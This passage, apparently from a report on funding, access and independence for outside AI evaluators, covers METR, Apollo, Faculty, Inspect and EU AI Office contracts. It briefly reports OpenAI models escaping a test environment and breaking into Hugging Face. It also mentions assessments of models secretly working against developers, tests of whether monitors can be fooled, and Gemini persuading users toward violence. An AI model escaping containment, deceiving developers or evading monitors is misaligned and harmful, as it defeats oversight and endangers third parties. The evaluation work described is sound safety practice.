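METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, if $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's time horizon, then

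$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a four-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

This test gets more expensive as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best models often fail. METR has already begun to simulate working with models that can do 200-hour tasks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, having one expert complete one such task would cost $20,000, and 50 tasks would cost $1 million.

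OpenAI included the time-horizon test among the outside assessments of GPT-5. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Both developers released other models that year, so METR doesn't publish a summary for every release.

Anthropic also asks METR to review its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models do not pose unacceptable dangers. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, for one of them, it saw a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Anthropic also supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

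These reviews come closest to routine use, because a new risk report now usually leads to a METR review. The stress tests of monitoring systems have happened once at Anthropic and once at OpenAI. No law requires either company to continue. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

### Donations without fees

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which cites METR's tax filing. That October, METR announced its first large institutional grant, about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Some of the grant must count towards other years, since it exceeds METR's total contributions for 2024. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

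METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each cost $400,000 a year, twice the earlier assumption because METR competes with AI companies for the same people, 50 staff would cost $20 million a year and the $71 million in commitments would last about three and a half years. Spending on computing and paid experts would shorten that.

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees. A small part of its income comes from technical work for the EU's AI Office. Its rule on donations may become costly because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make many of its employees rich enough to become large donors. Some of them probably care more about AI safety than most rich people do, but METR would have to refuse their donations.

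METR accepts free model access from developers, which it describes as "significant free tokens" and uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It acknowledged in one report that this free access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies.

Some kinds of free support from developers could make METR more dependent on them than others. Free access to an unreleased model is like an accountant's free access to a client's invoices, because the model is the evidence METR examines. This kind of access isn't usually thought to compromise an audit. Free tokens for METR's own programming are more like free office software from a client, because they reduce METR's costs even when it isn't evaluating a model.

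METR could probably afford to pay for the tokens it now gets free. If it ran 100 long tasks on each of ten new models a year, with five attempts per task at $200 each, the total at list prices would be $1 million, or 1.4% of the money raised in 2026. But only OpenAI can provide access to an unreleased OpenAI model. An accountant's client has a legal duty to produce its invoices, whereas a developer can stop cooperating with METR whenever it likes. Paying for the tokens would therefore remove only the smaller part of METR's dependence on developers.

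### Coefficient Giving and the other evaluators

Other evaluators rely more heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety research. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
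| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone |

In one month of 2026, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Only part of this money goes to evaluation. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. But Redwood Research, which has helped investigate and test OpenAI's systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years.

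One funder's grant to Redwood is about as large as everything METR raised in six months. Coefficient Giving isn't on METR's published list of supporters, which has over a dozen others, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR could therefore probably survive losing any one donor better than Redwood could.

A large grant lets an evaluator hire people and plan for several years without pleasing a customer. But the donor can change its mind for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's work. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing many good proposals to favor its most important bets, and it bases part of its strategy on the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. A funder with that view has good reason to spend quickly now, and in 2029 it may have less money or different priorities.

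Epoch AI's grant averages $22.7 million a year. Coefficient Giving says the grant is more than double its support over the previous four years, so that support must have totalled less than $34 million, or $8.5 million a year. If funding returned to that level in 2029, Epoch AI would lose at least 63% of its income from Coefficient Giving just after roughly tripling its capacity.

Epoch AI would then have to decide what to keep. Rerunning old models after a software update, as it did for SWE-bench Verified, attracts little attention and would be easy to drop. People who use its figures for free would notice only when the figures were out of date. METR also lets anyone use Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit does. If METR ran short of money, that unit would have to maintain Hawk itself or find a replacement.

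Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field, which would help. Donors could also set aside part of each grant for upkeep after the grant ends. Two years of upkeep would more than double the grant for the insurance benchmark budgeted earlier. Funders may not like paying that much more for the same benchmark, but without upkeep it will soon be unreliable.

### What the companies promised in September

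In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. METR took no payment. The team spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

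Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12 to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who can watch a model during training and talk to the staff who build it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies later signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside assessments. Nobody had decided what evaluators could see or publish, or who would pay them.

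### METR and Faculty at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the designs because evaluators may also work for other developers. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

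Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

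METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level look at narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review.

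Anthropic had already hired a commercial evaluator. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and said it chose to do so because the work was important and urgent. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field. Each company's minimum is about 14 times what METR raised in 2026, but the companies have not said how much of the money would reach the evaluators at Anthropic.

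Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It set up a group to help customers adopt Claude, and Anthropic described plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Faculty published a damning finding about Claude, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain it to customers. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluator independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Faculty's fee may well meet the payment condition, but Accenture's wider relationship with Anthropic seems plainly to violate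 the condition on other business.

Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's evaluation fee without much harm, but it still has a conflict of interest because its Claude business is presumably worth more to it than the fee.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. It will check four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward such behavior. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.

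Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

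OpenAI has not disclosed whether it pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. METR has a rule against taking company money, which implies that it pays for its own work at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Six staff with tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legal advice or model designs | Yes, without a veto | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow agreed categories; METR can dispute them publicly |
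| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic; fee undisclosed | Employee-like access planned in September; more limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's in October; details undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential material; Apollo can explain their effect |
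| METR at OpenAI | METR, from donations | Model versions and records from one training run | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents; approved staff | Yes, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Inner workings of models during training; full extent undisclosed | Some findings | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

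Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation, such as that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the evidence against it can be used.

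These arrangements give evaluators much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

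OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but those people may not talk freely. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, engineers who have followed the dispute may say as little as possible.

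### Wanting to be let back in

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two new laws about AI evaluators, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, she asked what they were leaving out. METR refuses fees, but her question still applies to it because it also needs to be let back in. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR has disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked in a research center that also hosted some AI company staff.

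METR doesn't seem to be trying to please the companies it evaluates, and it publishes findings of a kind that companies rarely pay consultants to publish. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company was calling for a slower pace and preparing to sell shares. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, then said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

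But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "We redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to speed up too. That may be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, because only METR and Anthropic know how strong the hidden evidence is.

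This review was separate from the embedded scheme, but it shows how a company can limit an evaluation without asking for a more favorable assessment. The same happened when METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system over the summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR's new terms at Anthropic are clearly better on disclosure.

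A developer has even more influence when it chooses which questions evaluators investigate. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior at developers, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement is less expansive. An honest report on one training run can't reveal a problem in another. The researchers who signed a later version of the letter on independence want companies to admit several evaluators, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Softened findings would also be easier to detect, because evaluators who examined the same records could compare their published reports.

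### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs accepted that METR's access was a real step but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with documents while trying to design its own tests. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of procedure behind them.

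He is right about a full audit, but six people could do useful work on a narrower question, such as whether a monitoring system can be fooled. One METR researcher tested that in three weeks. The public may mistake a favorable answer to the narrow question for approval of the whole company. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, the access and other limits.

Staffing will be a bigger constraint for METR if other developers also let its evaluators work inside their companies. A team of six is more than 12% of METR's full-time staff, and a team that size at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about half the staff. METR has the money to hire, but it needs people who understand frontier models and have no close ties to the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that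 anyone with the expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies.

Anthropic can also bring in more organizations, since its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. In October, it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture could recruit far faster than METR, but the people who wrote the letter would presumably object to Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

### Money from a common pool

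In the September announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it had proposed the same in a policy framework in June. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture to examine it, while METR relies on donations.

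Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also wants companies and governments to pool money, because she fears a repeat of the credit-rating failures before 2008. With a pool, Faculty would no longer depend on Anthropic for its evaluation fee. The pool would also help evaluators that can't attract a large donor, and it could pay for upkeep that donors tend to neglect, provided the companies couldn't withdraw after a bad report. Anthropic has not said publicly how much it would contribute.

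More money would not by itself give evaluators enough time or access. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit five days, and then received four. A pooled fund could have paid for 20 days of testing, but OpenAI would still have set the release date.

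## Governments as users: Britain's Inspect and the EU AI Office's contracts

Governments can fund evaluations from taxes, and some can also order developers to cooperate, which METR's donors cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own evaluation software and gives it away, but it tests models only with their developers' consent. The European Union's AI Office has had legal powers over the same developers since August 2026, and it pays outside organizations to develop tests.

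### Building an evaluation in Inspect

AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024. JJ Allaire, who founded the company behind the data analysis program RStudio, wrote it during a sabbatical at the institute, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Allaire explains that he wanted governments, researchers and developers to have a common technical basis for testing models. Free release also lets outsiders check how a government tests models, as OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out.

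An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a list of questions, each with an ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending it the question once or by letting it work through many steps. The scorer judges the answer.

The documentation for UK AISI's Inspect includes an example test of computer-security advice. One question asks how to store passwords securely, and the ideal answer names two suitable methods for scrambling them. The solver tells the model to reply in a few words, and the scorer has a model grade the reply, as Promptfoo can. Unless the user chooses another grader, the model being tested grades its own answers, which is convenient for a first try but unsuitable for an audit.

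Inspect then saves a log of the questions, answers and scores. Someone who doubts a result can open the log and see whether the model gave bad advice or the grader misread a good answer. To test another company's model, the user only has to change the model's name in the command.

Tests of agents have the same structure. In a hacking test, the solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where it can't damage anything else. The scorer checks for secret text that the agent could find only by solving the challenge. The user can limit how long the agent works or how much it spends.

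### What a shared format saves

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, used to maintain its own evaluation software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Inspect was likely to gain features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its tests into the formats its partners used.

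Suppose five organizations each have 20 tests and want to run all 100. If each uses its own format, every test needs converting four times, which makes 400 conversions. At eight hours each and the $100 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost $320,000. With one shared format, each organization would convert its own 20 tests once, at a total cost of $80,000, and new tests would need no conversion.

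Switching had drawbacks for Apollo too. It expected to spend weeks moving its old tests and to find new bugs along the way. It gave up control over the design and now has to wait for someone else to add what it needs. Apollo accepted this partly because it trusted Inspect's team to maintain the software for at least a few years.

METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and UK AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect too. Husain named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among Inspect's adopters in 2025. Anthropic has since built Petri, an Inspect add-on that tests how models behave in invented scenarios, and UK AISI lists other add-ons from Hugging Face and Transluce.

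*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) shows how much work Inspect can save a small team. The researchers compared AI agents on two security tests, one of attack and one of defense. They used a version of the attack test, Cybench, from Inspect Evals, a free library of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but found no public Inspect version of the defense test and had to write one. Inspect tracked the cost of each attempt and stopped any agent that exceeded its budget, usually $2.10.

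### Who pays for Inspect

AISI and Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, now develop Inspect together, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code. AISI pays its share of the cost from its own budget. In October 2025, Britain's science ministry, DSIT, planned to give AISI £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). With 2% annual inflation, the last £60 million would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. The plan gives one figure for the whole institute, so the same money has to cover Inspect and AISI's testing and research.

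In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. The announcement doesn't specify how many years the money covers. If AISI spent it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

Despite AISI's large budget, the library of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, was short of money in late 2025. AISI had paid the nonprofit Arcadia Impact to manage it since January. For September to November, Arcadia asked for enough to raise its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. It expected £53,000, enough for 1.2, because AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to include value-added tax. Arcadia estimated in *Inspect Evals* that this would pay for about two thirds of the engineering time needed to answer bug reports and review new code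 promptly.

Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 to fill the gap, and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, gave $10,000 from money he distributes for others, and the researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over.

The amounts were small by AISI's standards. Arcadia put the cost of three staff at £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year, which is 0.6% of £60 million. A year earlier, AISI had signed a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations for about five months. Its stated purpose was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (Contracts Finder, 2025). AISI evidently preferred buying new tests to repairing old ones.

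Six AISI staff and two at its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told Arcadia about their problems with the library. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example when a badly configured tool stopped an agent from doing its task and the software recorded a low score anyway. An update to one outside software package broke some evaluations completely. Users therefore ran their own checks before relying on a test, so several teams were checking the same code, partly at AISI's expense.

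By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining Inspect Evals, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The library now accepts code only from approved contributors. Other users can report a problem and send in their logs, or list a test they host and maintain themselves. The policy probably saves reviewing time, which Arcadia had found grew with every new contributor, but it also leaves fewer people to fix the library.

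Some of the work around Inspect has even less secure funding. Meridian Labs based two of its add-ons on the code of a programmer who was living on donations a month at a time. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, the programmer asked for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

If AISI stopped paying for Inspect, its users would keep the code, as Promptfoo's users would if OpenAI neglected that project. But METR, Apollo and several governments would all need to replace the same engineers at once. Because they share the tool, they don't each pay for its maintenance, so none of them has a budget ready to take it over. They could reduce this risk by each promising a small annual payment that starts only if AISI's support falls below an agreed level.

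### The EU AI Office's contracts

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

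The EU AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August, some about safety, security and developers' use of independent evaluators. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

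The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), probably fewer than METR has. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The staff can't all be experts in virology, hacking and persuasion, so in 2025 the Commission invited bids for outside help in six lots. The budgets below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post about the tender, and the winning bids may have been lower.

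| Subject of the lot | Budget | Organizations involved |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR has a contract on this risk |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor; leader unclear |
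| Sociotechnical risks, such as threats to fundamental rights | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with four other organizations and academics |
| Software and computing for testing agents | About €1.1 million | Unclear |

The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar work for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and which test results should cause concern. They then develop new tests that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and report template. They also brief the Office on new developments and carry out special studies on request.

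FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, was selected to lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk for three years, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If the consortium's six organizations shared €1.8 million equally, each would get €100,000 a year, about the cost of one specialist. METR's contract covers methods for assessing loss of control. The sociotechnical work is due to finish at the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

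The six lots together come to about €3 million a year, compared with AISI's £60 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because AISI's budget includes its staff and research, while the EU pays its own officials separately. Still, the EU's budget has to cover tests for five kinds of risk, and it would pay for only a handful of benchmarks like the insurance example, with two years of upkeep each.

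Britain's AISI develops Inspect, but it also buys evaluations from other organizations. In July 2025 it awarded a contract on cyber and autonomous abilities to Rethink Priorities, one of 18 bidders, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The sixth lot of the EU AI Office's contracts pays for testing software, and the contractor could build on Inspect instead of starting from scratch.

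Inspect and the EU's new tests differ mainly in who benefits. Improvements to Inspect help every evaluator that uses it. The EU's tests will be private, which will keep them out of developers' training data but require other governments to get permission to use them. When the contracts end, around the start of 2029, the Commission will own tests that need constant repair, and it will have to train its own staff to do that or hire the contractors again.

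Another difficulty is that the AI Office relies on a few specialists who also work with companies it could fine. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation, and SecureBio has tested models for both. Their knowledge of the models makes them useful, but developers may be more careful about what they show evaluators who also advise the Office. The Office could partly compensate by using its legal powers to get documents that voluntary evaluators never see.

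### Donors paying for a regulator's tests

The contracts didn't cover everything the Office needed before enforcement began. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, arranged $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop manipulation tests for the Office's consortium. Its fund for global catastrophic risks provided $400,000 and its members provided $100,000. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the Office had a mandate to enforce safety standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity to do so.

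FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can change a developer's behavior. The group found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused to endorse it when asked directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Founders Pledge also arranged $200,000 for Apart Research, which was running a six-month project on manipulation for the Office. The two grants total $700,000, or about €610,000 at $1.15 to the euro, which is half the value of the manipulation lot. Donors were therefore paying for a large part of a program that a law had created and a public contract was already supposed to fund.

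Commercial demand was unlikely to fill this gap. According to Founders Pledge, Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a formal capability, so other developers had less reason to buy a test for it.

The gap Founders Pledge describes is believable given the size of the contracts, although the group presumably wants its grants to look important, and how much of the work was ready by August 2 isn't public. Donors can also move faster than a public tender. But the Commission could get used to paying less than a test costs, and donors' interests could decide which parts of the law it can enforce. A donor worried about human extinction may pay for a biology test and not for one on discrimination, although the Act covers both.

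### What a regulator needs from a test

A researcher can correct a flawed score after publishing it, but a regulator may use the score to restrict a product or impose a fine, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The regulator then has to convince judges who have also heard the developer's experts that the test is sound.

Repeatability is the most basic requirement. Founders Pledge points out that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record the conditions of the test. It gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. CAISI has adopted the coalition's common format for results.

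Even a careful log can leave something out. Kassianik and colleagues ran some OpenAI models before and after OpenAI verified their account. Verification can change which security requests a model accepts, but the log headers didn't record the account's status. The researchers had to add it themselves, and a developer's lawyer would be quick to ask about the omission.

The Office also needs evidence of validity, meaning here that a low score reflects a lack of dangerous ability. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing about 91% of them. The models' safeguards worked against an ordinary user, but the scores don't measure what the models could do for someone who got around them. A regulator would need to measure both the safeguards and the underlying ability.

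This is why the EU's contracts include work that researchers often skip. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (2026) lists quality checks, human baselines and studies comparing AI performance with that of experts among its tasks for the Office. A model that correctly answers 40% of questions about handling viruses may be alarming if trained virologists answer 20%, and much less so if they answer 90%.

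Enforcement also needs larger tests. If the Office treated a success rate above 20% as a serious risk and a model succeeded on 24 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 32%, so the developer could argue that the true rate is below 20%. The Office would need about 440 tasks for the whole interval to be above 20% at the same success rate. At the $1,700 a task assumed in the insurance budget, writing them would cost about $750,000, more than half the value of the manipulation lot. Checking them and running them on each new model would add to the cost.

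Some tests also need secure handling. For example, questions that measure how much a model can help with biological weapons could be useful to a criminal. UK AISI's playbook describes the infrastructure required, including isolated machines for running untrusted code and a system that records every request to a developer's model. According to AISI, each serious evaluation team has tended to build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it.

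Keeping test questions secret is harder to reconcile with a fair hearing. The AI Act gives a developer the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined. The developer will want to inspect the test, and the questions it sees may no longer be usable for testing its next model. The Office could show the developer only the disputed questions and replace them afterwards, or ask members of its expert panel to check the rest. Both options cost money, so the budget for a regulator's test should include replacement questions from the start.

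### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

Most companies will face the AI Act's testing duties through products rather than general-purpose models. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, deciding on credit and marking exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

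Most providers on this list may assess themselves. A company that sells hiring software in the EU doesn't need an outside auditor for its conformity assessment, whereas an employer that uses the same software in New York may need one every year. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check. The Act therefore creates more demand for tools and advice that help companies test their own systems than for independent audits.

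These rules were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. Amendments to the Act moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. The delays of 16 and 12 months don't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The delay hurts firms that prepared on time. A testing company that hired five specialists for the August 2026 deadline, at the $200,000 a year each assumed earlier, would spend about $1.3 million on them during the extra 16 months. Some customers might still want to prepare early, but the company can't tell them that the law requires them to buy now. A hiring-software company that finished its assessment in 2026 has paid for work that its rivals can put off, and it may have to repeat some of that work if its product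 changes before the new date.

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't say what level is appropriate for an exam-marking program. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to fill in the details by April 2025 but missed the deadline. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each company has to hire lawyers and engineers to guess what regulators will accept, and small companies are the least able to absorb the expense of a wrong guess.

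Testing bodies need the standards too. If a body assessed exam-marking software in 2026 by comparing it with one human marker, and the final standard required three markers, it would have to redo the work or defend a certificate that was no longer worth much. Companies would have paid for many tests that nobody had validated, much as New York's employers did.

That is a good reason to delay the legal duty, but delaying it doesn't pay for the standards or for the testing firms' staff in the meantime. The EU could have used the extra months to pay testing bodies for trial assessments of real products. The trials would have shown the standards writers which requirements were too vague to check and given early investors some income.

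New York postponed its hiring law twice before enforcing it, and the EU has now moved its deadline by more than a year, so companies have a reason to wait until late 2027 before buying any tests. If many wait, testing firms will have little work for most of the delay and then more orders than they can handle.

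## British and Singaporean programs to get companies to buy AI testing

Britain and Singapore have tried to find customers for AI testing without a broad law like the EU's. Britain has concentrated on improving the firms that sell tests, while Singapore has concentrated on introducing testing firms to companies that already use AI. Both governments hope that companies using AI will eventually pay for tests, but there is little evidence that they will.

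### Why companies don't buy

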